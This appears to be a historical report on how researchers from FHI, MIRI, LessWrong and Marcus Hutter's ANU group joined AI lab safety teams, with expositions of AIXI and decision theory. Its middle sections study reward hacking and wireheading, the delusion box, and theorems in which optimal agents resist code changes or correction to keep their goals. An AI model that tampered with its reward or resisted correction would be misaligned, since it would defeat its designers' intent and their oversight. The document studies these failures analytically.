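# How researchers from FHI, MIRI and Marcus Hutter's group joined AI lab safety teams, 2014 to 2021

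## The four starting points and the labs' first safety teams

AI safety research studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. In 2014 very few people did this for a living, and most of them worked at small institutes. By 2021 three companies, DeepMind in London and OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, employed researchers whose stated job was AI safety. Some early recruits had passed through one of four places: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California; the discussion site LessWrong, whose readers held local meetups; and computer scientist Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra.

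### The four places around 2014

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's future, with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, and a small portion of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reports that from 2005 to 2016, 60% of FHI's funding came from the Oxford Martin School, which Martin had funded, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Amlin's share funded a project on risk models in insurance.

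FHI grew from three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its first years to about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. It first worked on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became its main focus only after Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009 and the AI chapter outgrew the rest. That chapter became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

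LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 as an FHI side project. Sandberg counts the blog as part of the institute's outreach. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* credits the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, with starting it, and lists Bostrom among the early contributors. This evidence supports saying only that FHI helped to start the blog. Its main writers were Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the basis of a new community site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog.

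After making less progress on AI safety than he wanted, Yudkowsky turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work needed so that he could find and train researchers later, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. The site's yearly census, *2014 Survey Results*, drew 1,503 respondents, of whom only 42 gave AI as their profession. On the question about types of global catastrophe, 244 chose unfriendly AI and 310 chose an engineered pandemic. Of the respondents, 154 went to meetups regularly and another 325 had gone once or a few times. Eighty-three lived in Australia, where Hutter's group was based. The census was voluntary, so it is a poor guide to the total readership, and activity on the site had already peaked in 2011 to 2013.

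It is unclear who funded LessWrong in 2014. The EA Forum entry on LessWrong lists three large funders as of July 2022, but the two largest, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund, did not yet exist in 2014.

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to build a safe advanced AI itself, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023). Burden et al. date the name change to 2012, while doc.surf's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says the institute sold the old name in December 2012 and adopted the new one in January 2013.

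MIRI depended on donations. Its *2014 review* (2015) reports $1,237,557 in contributions for the year, including about $250,000 from the Thiel Foundation and about $105,000 from Jed McCaleb. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and two others put up $200,000 to match smaller gifts. MIRI had only one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015. Fourteen local groups around the world, called MIRIx, also met to study its research agenda, and around 85 people had attended at least one of their workshops.

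MIRI and FHI were close. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, and MIRI hosted Bostrom in Berkeley on the book tour for *Superintelligence*. Armstrong and three MIRI researchers wrote *Corrigibility*, a paper on how to build an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down.

Hutter's group began separately in academic computer science. Hutter trained in physics and informatics in Munich and had worked since 2000 on universal artificial intelligence, his name for a mathematical theory of ideal agents centred on a model called AIXI. *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* does not list safety among the programme's topics. It gives no headcount or budget, only a 2018 notice that some PhD scholarships and a postdoc position were on hold. Hutter moved to DeepMind in 2019, where he is a senior researcher, and holds an honorary chair at ANU.

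### Rewards, and how agents game them

People at these places tended to picture an advanced AI as an agent that maximises something. Burden et al. say the whole field tended to do this in the 2000s, and note that humans are intelligent but do not obviously work that way. However, one branch of machine learning builds systems that fit this description almost literally.

That branch is reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. At first it acts more or less at random. Training then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, so the agent learns to collect as high a total as it can, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. Games suit this method because their scores can serve as rewards. According to Google DeepMind, its program DQN learned to play 49 Atari games from the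 raw pixels on the screen by trying to maximise the score.

Outside games, someone has to specify the reward, and it is easy to specify the wrong one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when its camera detects no mess. The robot can earn this reward by cleaning up, but also by covering the mess with something opaque or switching off its vision. The last two are examples of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's intent.

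Wireheading is the special case of reward hacking in which the agent takes control of the reward signal or the sensors that feed it. The robot that throws a sheet over the spill is reward hacking, and the robot that disables its camera is also wireheading. In a racing game that gives points for coins, where the coins reappear after a few seconds, an agent that circles the same three coins forever and never finishes the race is reward hacking. If it finds a bug that lets it write any number into the score counter, it is wireheading.

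Both are instances of Goodhart's law (after the economist Charles Goodhart), the principle that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure when it is optimised hard. An option's measured reward is M = V + E, where V is what the designer wants and E is the error in the measurement. An agent that can choose only between a few ordinary options will pick the one with the highest M and mostly get a decent V. An agent that can search through millions may find some where E is enormous, and it will pick one of those.

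The harm depends on the size of the errors. If E always stays between -e and e, for some small e, the chosen option's V is at most 2e below the best available, and the designer has little to fear. This bound isn't guaranteed when the robot can switch off its camera. The danger therefore tends to grow with the agent's ability to find unusual options. Amodei and colleagues suggest that this is why the problem had received so little study, because an agent may need to be fairly sophisticated before it can hack its reward dangerously.

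### The labs and their first safety researchers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. In January 2011, Hassabis gave a talk at the first AI conference run by Oxford's FHI, where Bostrom's draft of *Superintelligence* was also circulating. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

DeepMind's first safety team is harder to date. TIME reports that Legg has led the company's technical safety team but gives no starting date. The earliest dated work is a paper that Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong of FHI presented at a machine learning conference in New York in June 2016. According to the Future of Humanity Institute notice, it explored how people could repeatedly and safely interrupt a reinforcement learning agent. Apparently late in 2016, Business Insider reported that Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined DeepMind's "AI safety group", but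 that it was unclear when the group had formed. The group therefore formed in 2016 at the latest, and may be older. By March 2018 it wanted to hire more people with PhDs in machine learning, according to Leike's interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*.

OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit on 11 December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in commitments from donors (OpenAI, 2015). In the announcement, OpenAI warned of the damage that human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly", but did not mention a safety team. The donors included Peter Thiel, whose foundation supported MIRI, and Musk, who also gave to FHI.

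At least two researchers with a record in safety joined OpenAI within nine months of its founding. Brockman's *Team update* welcomed Paul Christiano, a PhD student at Berkeley who had written at length about safety. OpenAI's *Team update August* welcomed Dario Amodei from Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. The year of Amodei's move comes from a podcast transcript from the Future of Life Institute (2016), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, which says he had "recently moved" as of 31 August 2016.

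Sources differ on when Christiano joined OpenAI. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* described him as an OpenAI researcher in June 2016, but according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he worked there from 2017 to 2021, leading alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). He may have worked there alongside his doctorate at first and full-time later. In September 2026 he returned to join the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees safety practices at the company.

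On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, by then a vice president, was leaving and planning a new project with several colleagues. The project became Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic called itself a safety and research company from the start, so its safety team has no separate starting date. Commenters in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* noted that Christiano had also left OpenAI at about the same time and that Leike had joined to lead alignment there.

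### Who counts, and on what evidence

This report counts a researcher as coming from one of the four starting points if a document shows that they studied at, worked at, visited or regularly attended it before joining a lab's safety or policy research team between 2014 and 2021. Reading LessWrong or *Superintelligence* is not enough. Policy research teams include units such as the one DeepMind launched in October 2017 to study the ethical and social effects of AI (DeepMind, 2017).

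Contact with FHI is evidence of a route into a lab only if it came before the researcher joined. Sandberg prints a photograph of Leike in a safety discussion at FHI on 20 January 2018, but Leike already worked at DeepMind by then, so the photograph is not evidence that he came through FHI. For the same reason, Orseau's paper with Armstrong shows that their two institutions worked together, but not how Orseau came to the subject.

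Thesis acknowledgements are among the better sources for tracing these researchers' connections. They have a date, and they name people the author chose to thank, usually before anyone knew what career would follow. They are weak evidence of how much each person helped, because students thank generously, and a supervisor of four years may share a sentence with a visitor who gave one useful comment.

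Event notices give the place and date, and often a speaker, but seldom list who attended. Annual reports have the same gap when they give only totals. MIRI's figure of around 85 workshop participants helps in judging the size of the network but doesn't show whether any particular person was part of it.

There is little evidence of the researchers' motives besides interviews. Krakovna told the Future of Life Institute that she became involved in the rationality community (the circle around LessWrong) during graduate school, came to believe there that AI safety mattered, and joined DeepMind's safety team after finishing her PhD. She mentions no meetup, so counting her under the LessWrong route would require a second document. People also tell such stories years afterwards, when they know how things turned out, and can come to remember a chance encounter as a turning point.

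The affiliations printed on papers can mislead about dates, though they look like the strongest evidence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists Christiano at UC Berkeley in the same month that eWeek called him an OpenAI researcher, and both may have been true. An affiliation shows which institution an author chose to name on a given paper, and a move to a lab can come some months before or after it appears there.

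All of this evidence over-represents people who wrote things down and were hired. The 2014 census counted 479 people who had been to at least one LessWrong meetup, but the labs' first safety teams had only a handful of positions.

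## Hutter's group: what its students learned

Two people who shaped DeepMind's early safety work wrote their doctoral theses under Hutter. Shane Legg finished his in Switzerland in 2008, two years before he co-founded the company. Jan Leike finished his in Canberra in November 2016, around the time he joined its safety group. Both men learned a precise way to ask what an agent would do if it were as good as possible at collecting reward, though neither thesis contains a method for making a real system safe. That question leads fairly quickly to wireheading, where the agent tampers with its own reward signal.

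### From prediction to AIXI

The theory starts with prediction. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff asked how to guess the next bit in a string of 0s and 1s when all one knows about the source is that a computer could simulate it. Any answer needs a prior, a starting probability for each possible string before the data come in. Solomonoff's idea, as Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, explains it, was to feed coin flips into a universal computer (one that can run any program) and ask how likely each output is:

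M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Here x is the string seen so far, M(x) is its prior probability, and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. Coin flips produce a given 10-bit program about once in a thousand tries, and every extra bit halves the chance. In the programming language C, one short line prints 1s forever, while a program for the digits of π is at least ten times as long, so the prior gives the string of 1s a far higher probability. The prior is therefore a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

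To predict, one discards the programs that contradict the data and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. Solomonoff proved that these predictions converge very quickly to the best possible ones for any computable source. But nobody can compute M exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce the right output.

A predictor only watches. In the late 1990s Hutter extended the idea to an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. The candidates are now environments, programs that take in the agent's actions and return percepts, each made up of an observation and a reward. Write ν for a candidate environment and K(ν) for the length of the shortest program that computes it. The weighted mixture of all candidates is

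ξ(history) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(history), summed over every environment ν

where ν(history) is the probability that ν would return the percepts in that history, given the agent's actions. AIXI chooses its action at time t as follows, with brackets after each operation showing what it ranges over:

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(xₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ] · ξ(xₜ … xₘ, given the past and the actions)

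The equation is easiest to read from the right. The ξ term is the probability of one possible future. The square bracket is the total reward in that future, where each r is the reward at one step and each γ is a discount that sets how much that step counts. Each Σ averages over the percepts x that might come back, and each max means the agent will take its best action at that step. The argmax at the front returns the best first action. The last step is m, which the definition lets grow without limit.

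A toy example with invented program lengths illustrates the formula. An agent gets three presses on a machine with two buttons, and all rewards count equally.

| Environment | Left pays | Right pays | Shortest program | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 2 bits | 1/4 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 |

The weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Three presses on the left earn 1.5 in either environment. If the agent presses right first in A, it gets nothing, learns that it is in A, and earns 1 from two presses on the left. In B it gets 1 and keeps pressing right, for a total of 3. The average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3, or about 1.67, so AIXI tries the right button. With only one press, it would compare 0.5 with 1/3 and choose left. The formula has no separate rule for exploring. The agent explores when it expects to gain at least as much reward as it gives up.

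### The intelligence measure and Legg's career

The same weights give a way to score any agent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI, and settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ(π) is the intelligence of agent π, and V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect in environment μ. E contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1, so rewards need no discounting. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it does nothing useful outside chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher, because it learns simple patterns in almost every environment. AIXI gets the highest possible score. This is partly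 by design, since the measure descends from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. They defend the razor mainly on the grounds that people generally consider it rational and that using it improves scores on IQ tests. This is evidence about what people call intelligent, but it doesn't show which environments an agent is likely to meet.

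Legg had studied Solomonoff induction, one half of the theory, before he worked with Hutter. According to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*, he grew up in New Zealand and wrote his master's thesis on the subject at the University of Auckland. He did his doctoral research over four years at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano where Hutter had worked. By the time Legg defended his thesis on 17 June 2008, the notice in USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) listed Hutter at the Australian National University. Legg therefore belongs to this route through his supervisor and did not need to study in Canberra.

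In the last chapter of his thesis, Legg asked whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. He argued that even a small chance of such machines in the foreseeable future was reason to prepare early, because ethical thinking has usually lagged behind technology. He called the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then known, perhaps the leading organisation working on safe AI, but noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. The institute included a paper by Hutter in its core readings. The two groups therefore knew each other's work at least six years before the labs' first safety hires.

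From Lugano, Legg went to the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience centre at University College London. A talk he gave there or nearby, listed in Upcoming's *Machine Super Intelligence*, covered AIXI, the brain, and again whether a superintelligent machine was a good idea. He kept working on the measure for a while after co-founding DeepMind. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) lists DeepMind as his affiliation and examines whether the formula could become a practical test.

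In 2011 Legg also answered questions about AI risk for LessWrong. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He ranked AI as the number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

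However, Legg did not think that researchers should solve safety before working on general AI. Nobody yet knew how such a system would work, he said, so abstract analysis of its dangers would be very shaky. He also feared that if large companies and governments became alarmed late and in secret, they might start an arms race. These views are consistent with his founding an AI company and later leading safety work there, though he did not give them as his reasons. As of 2025, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* still described him as a recent senior researcher at Google DeepMind.

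### Seizing the reward channel

AIXI's formula leads to wireheading because the reward r is whatever number arrives on the reward channel. If some sequence of actions makes the channel read 1 for ever, the formula will favour it. Yudkowsky made this argument early on, as Dixon-Luinenburg (2020) notes on LessWrong.

In 2011 Mark Ring of IDSIA and Laurent Orseau, then at a research institute in Paris, worked out the problem in more detail in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The paper places an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent produces an ordinary action for the world and a small program for the box. The box runs the program on the incoming percept and passes the result to the agent. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

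A reinforcement learning agent will set the box to report a reward of 1. Let P be the agent's probability that its world contains a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if so. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Honest work is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, because 1 is the most the agent could earn in a world without a box. The first exceeds the second once

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

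If honest work scores 0.5, the agent cheats once it is two-thirds sure there is a box. If honest work scores 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. These are upper limits because the calculation assumes that honest work gets a perfect score wherever there is no box, so the agent may well switch sooner.

Ring and Orseau then asked whether a different objective would help. A goal-seeking agent, which scores a point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, will forge those observations if that is quicker than reaching the goal. A prediction-seeking agent will set the box to output something so regular that it never guesses wrong. Both do worse than the reward-seeker in one respect, because they have to replace their observations, while the reward-seeker can alter the reward alone and still observe the world.

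Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which gains by ruling out possible environments, leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing from signals it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that this kind of agent may be the best suited to general AI. That seems premature, because an agent that never fools itself could still do great damage with its experiments, and nothing in its objective refers to people.

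In the second half of the paper, the world can also overwrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau considered a simplified case in which the code can only be replaced by a "simpleton" program that leaves the box reporting zeros. The optimal reinforcement learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. Because the box supplies full reward at every step, only losing its code can lower the agent's total. This matters more for safety than the cheating, because an agent that has taken over its reward has a reason to resist anyone who might switch it off. Ring and Orseau presented their results as "statements" with "arguments", and the survival result covers only the optimal agent in this special case. The paper and its companion won the 2011 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize.

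Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, replied in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He proposed computing an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of from its raw inputs. An agent that values a clean room would then gain nothing from a forged picture of one, if it knows the picture is forged. This requires an accurate model, but he argued that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair answer to the objection, but designers must still identify the things they care about inside a model that the agent has learned for itself.

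### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

While the delusion box changes what an agent perceives, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) examines what happens when an agent can change what it values. The students Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and Mayank Daswani wrote it with Hutter at ANU, and the work grew out of a MIRIx workshop. They started from a 2008 claim by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. They wanted to know when this is true.

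Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes) with the constant 1. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the agent expects to win 60% of its games if it leaves itself alone and 5% after the change, when every move will look perfect to it. What it does depends on how the designer defined the value of a plan:

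- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. It compares 1 per game with 0.6, and makes the change.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts that future as if its present way of choosing moves will stay in control. It sees 0.6 either way, so it is indifferent and may make the change by accident.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how its altered self would play. It compares 0.05 with 0.6, and declines.

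Everitt and colleagues proved general versions of all three results. Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The new theorem shows that under every optimal policy of a realistic agent, any change the agent makes to itself leaves its actual choices just as good by its original standard. This improves on Hibbard's result for safety because a designer can't count on the agent finding the one harmless policy among many.

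The theorem assumes that the agent already knows what each modification would do, but a learning system would have to find this out. It also does not prevent the delusion box problem. A realistic chess agent may still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins, because that changes the agent's input without changing its utility function.

A bigger worry is that the realistic agent protects its original goal even when the designer got that goal wrong. Everitt and colleagues pointed out that it will resist correction, the problem Nate Soares of MIRI, Armstrong and others had described in *Corrigibility*. An agent meant to learn its goal over time has a similar flaw, since it may change itself to stop learning and so keep the goal it started with. Everitt later joined DeepMind, where he kept working on these failures.

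### Leike's case against AIXI's optimality

Hutter and Legg had presented AIXI as the best possible general agent. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike showed that the known arguments for this claim were much weaker than they had seemed.

Legg had already explained part of the difficulty with an example from Hutter. An agent must choose between two unmarked doors and can't go back. One leads to "heaven", with plentiful reward for ever, and the other to "hell", with none. No agent can be sure of choosing well, because the doors are swapped in another possible environment. AIXI therefore can't match an agent that knows in advance which door is which, and its defenders needed a weaker standard.

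One such standard is Pareto optimality. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and in 2008 Legg counted this among the strongest known results for a general-purpose agent. Leike proved that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always takes the same action.

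The example of the two doors suggests why. Suppose another policy earns more reward than "always press left" in some environment. At some point there, the two policies must act differently. A second computable environment is identical up to that point, then gives full reward forever if the agent presses left and none if it does anything else. The other policy does worse in this second environment, so it isn't at least as good everywhere. The same construction works for any policy, however foolish, so Pareto optimality gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

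Hutter had also proved that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum in any class of environments where some general agent's performance does. Orseau showed in 2013 that AIXI does not converge across all computable environments, so Hutter's result can't guarantee optimal performance there either.

Leike's other main negative result concerns the prior. The length of a program depends on which universal computer runs it, and an agent that acts may never collect enough data for that difference not to matter. Theorists usually treat the difference as harmless because changing computers alters every length by at most a fixed number of bits, and a predictor soon has enough data to outweigh it.

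The two-button example can show this too if we add a third environment, C, in which left gives a reward of 0.5 and a single press on the right ends all reward for ever. On an ordinary computer the trap takes extra code. If C's program is 10 bits long, its weight is 1/1024 and AIXI still tries the right button. But someone could build a universal computer on which C's program is a single bit and the other two keep their lengths. The rescaled weights are then 2/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 4/7 for C. Pressing right first now gives an average total reward of 2/7 × 1 + 1/7 × 3 + 4/7 × 0, or about 0.71, against 1.5 for staying on the left. The agent therefore stays on the left, and because left gives 0.5 in all three environments, it never sees any evidence against C. More presses don't help, and if B is the true environment, the agent loses half the available reward for ever.

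Leike called a prior of this kind dogmatic. It can lock the agent into a bad policy for as long as that policy yields some reward. He concluded that AIXI's remaining claim to optimality and the Legg-Hutter measure are both subjective, since they depend on the prior that someone picks. To dismiss such a perverse computer as one nobody would pick, a defender of the theory would need to explain which computers are reasonable. That would undercut one of the theory's main attractions, which is that it has, in Hutter's description, no parameters to set.

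The thesis also has a positive result, about Thompson sampling. An agent using this strategy draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. With the dogmatic weights above, it would draw B about one time in seven and try the right button. Leike proved that the strategy's value converges to that of the best policy. This guarantee is limited, because if C is the real environment, trying the right button ruins the agent, which then counts as optimal only because it can no longer do any better. To show that the total loss grows more slowly than time, Leike had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

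### What the theory leaves out

Critics have long complained that AIXI ignores how much computation it would need. Leike agreed, and noted that neural networks easily outperform its practical approximations. He proposed treating AIXI as a description of strong AI without the engineering details, and warned against using it as a plan for building such a system.

Unlimited computation would not let an agent avoid mistakes while learning either. Legg gave the example of a machine with N buttons, only one of which gives a reward. Any general agent has to try them more or less one at a time, so the expected number of mistakes doubles with each extra bit needed to specify the right button. In Solomonoff's prediction problem, the total error grows only in proportion to the number of bits. Legg called the lack of good results on learning speed a significant weakness.

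Hutter considers the separation from computation a strength. In his lectures at a programme on AI safety in November 2025, he argued that the theory reduces all the conceptual problems of AI to purely computational ones, according to the summary in the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* (2025). He and his colleagues have been working on some of those problems. His publication list, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, includes a 2023 paper on Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. They proved that it converges to AIXI.

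"Language Modeling Is Compression", a 2024 paper on the same list, tests language models as compressors. A good predictor can compress data because it can store likely data in fewer bits. Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These results make a general-purpose predictor seem less remote than it did in 2008. They provide much less evidence about planning and acting, the other half of AIXI.

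In their 2024 textbook, Hutter and two co-authors still call AIXI the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour, although Leike wrote in 2016 that his results ended that status. The phrase is defensible if "gold standard" means the best agent relative to a prior that someone has already chosen.

Critics also object that AIXI stands outside its world and only exchanges signals with it. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of its candidate worlds can contain AIXI or another agent like it. Leike made progress on this problem with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI. They used reflective oracles to build a class of environments large enough to include agents that reason about one another. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Cole Wyeth of the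 University of Waterloo lectured on the method at the Sydney programme.

At the same programme, according to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy raised two deeper objections to AIXI. The first was that AIXI assumes the true environment is among its candidates, but the real world is too complex to be on almost any learner's list. To address this, Kosoy uses ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. The second was that AIXI's beliefs and goals concern only its own actions and percepts, while alignment needs goals about the world itself. Without such goals, an agent can meet its objective with a forged signal, as three of Ring and Orseau's four agents did.

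In a 2024 talk titled "ASI Safety via AIXI", Hutter accepted that a very intelligent agent is a potential hazard unless its goals match those of humans. He does not claim that AIXI would be safe, but he argued that AIXI and its variants are ideal for studying the problem rigorously. He and Kosoy seem to disagree mostly about whether to repair the theory or replace its foundations.

### The students around Leike

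In the acknowledgements of his thesis, Leike thanks eleven fellow students. Besides Daswani, Everitt and Filan, they were John Aslanides, Emily Cutts Worthington, Sultan Javed, Tian Kruger, Jarryd Martin, Alexander Mascolo, Roshan Shariff and Buck Shlegeris. Some of them may have studied elsewhere or under other supervisors, since Leike also spent three months at the University of Alberta and visited the University of Freiburg.

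The evidence of a tie to Hutter's group is firmer for several of them. Hutter and Leike supervised Filan's honours thesis. Daswani and Everitt each contributed equally with Leike to a paper, and both worked with Hutter on the self-modification paper. Aslanides proofread parts of Leike's thesis, read a draft of the self-modification paper, and helped build a web demonstration of AIXI that Hutter announced in 2017.

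Leike thanks Hutter for forcing him to be completely rigorous and for supporting his "(unusual) endeavors". He also thanks MIRI for enabling him to run MIRIx workshops, and lists Google DeepMind, MIRI and FHI among the organisations that supported his travel. He had ties to all three before he finished his doctorate. The page gives no amounts or dates, so it doesn't show which contact came first, or whether DeepMind was already thinking of hiring him when it funded his travel.

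The students' interest in AI risk probably came from the LessWrong community as well as from Hutter. Leike thanks Filan, Cutts Worthington, Daswani and Shlegeris for encouraging him to read more of LessWrong and of Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with LessWrong readers. Canberra also had LessWrong meetups.

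## LessWrong meetups: from discussion evenings to a career

A LessWrong meetup was usually an evening of talk, games and snacks that a local reader had announced on the site. Two early members of DeepMind's safety group took part in meetups as doctoral students, Jan Leike in Canberra and Victoria Krakovna in Boston. Leike was already working on AI theory when he spoke at one. Krakovna was a statistician, and the community around the meetups changed what she worked on.

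### Evenings in Canberra

LessWrong readers in Canberra held what they called their first meetup on 12 February 2014. Solvent (2014) announced it in *Meetup : Inaugural Canberra meetup* on behalf of a friend who until then had only read the site. The friend was probably Daniel Filan, whose honours thesis Hutter and Leike supervised, because Filan (2014) offered in *Meetup : Second Canberra Meetup* to email people about later evenings. JGWeissman (2011) had announced a Canberra meetup more than two years earlier, in *Meetup : Canberra Meetup Saturday November 5th*, but no regular series seems to have followed.

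The 2014 group started by joining the weekly board games night of ANU's Computer Science Students' Association. From late May it met in room N101 of the university's computer science building, on the second Saturday and fourth Friday of each month, from 6 pm until late. These details come from notices of what the organisers planned, so some evenings may have gone differently.

Most of the early evenings had little to do with AI. The plan for the second meetup was to play paranoid debating, in which a group estimates a number while one member secretly tries to mislead the others. For the meetup on 12 April, everyone had to look into a "life hack", such as daily meditation or intermittent fasting, and the plan for 25 April was to discuss how well the hacks had worked. According to the meetup notices, 24 May would include an exercise in countering biases and a bluffing game called Liar's Dice,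 and 22 August would include a cooking lesson and lentil stew.

On 14 June 2014 Leike gave a short talk on decision theory. *Meetup : Canberra* (2014) introduces him as a PhD student in computer science at ANU and lists two theories for the evening, evidential and causal. Both recommend the action with the highest expected value, but they use different probabilities:

Evidential value of a = Σ P(o, given that the agent does a) · U(o)

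Causal value of a = Σ P(o, if an outside force made the agent do a) · U(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, and U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. The causal version counts only what the action causes, while the evidential version also counts what the action reveals about the world.

The two theories disagree in Newcomb's problem, the standard example. A predictor that is right 99% of the time offers someone two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory values the closed box alone at 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and both boxes at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Whatever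 the probability that it holds the million, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The problem is less far-fetched for an AI system than for a person, since anyone with a copy of a program can run it to see what it will do.

Six weeks later, on 25 July, a speaker called Nick was due to introduce anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist. The notice mentions the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers, and the Doomsday Argument, which this assumption can support. Suppose 100 billion humans have been born so far, and the final total is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. A random human has a 1 in 200 billion chance of being the 100 billionth born in the first case, and a 1 in 200 trillion chance in the second. Learning that one holds that place therefore favours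 the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, and raises its probability from 50% to about 99.9%. Many philosophers think something must be wrong with this argument, but they disagree about what.

Nick's topic was close to work at FHI. The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) credit Bostrom with the book *Anthropic Bias* and describe Armstrong as looking for decision rules that give the right answer in such cases. The Canberra group also read people at MIRI, and devoted an evening on guilt to a series of blog posts by Nate Soares.

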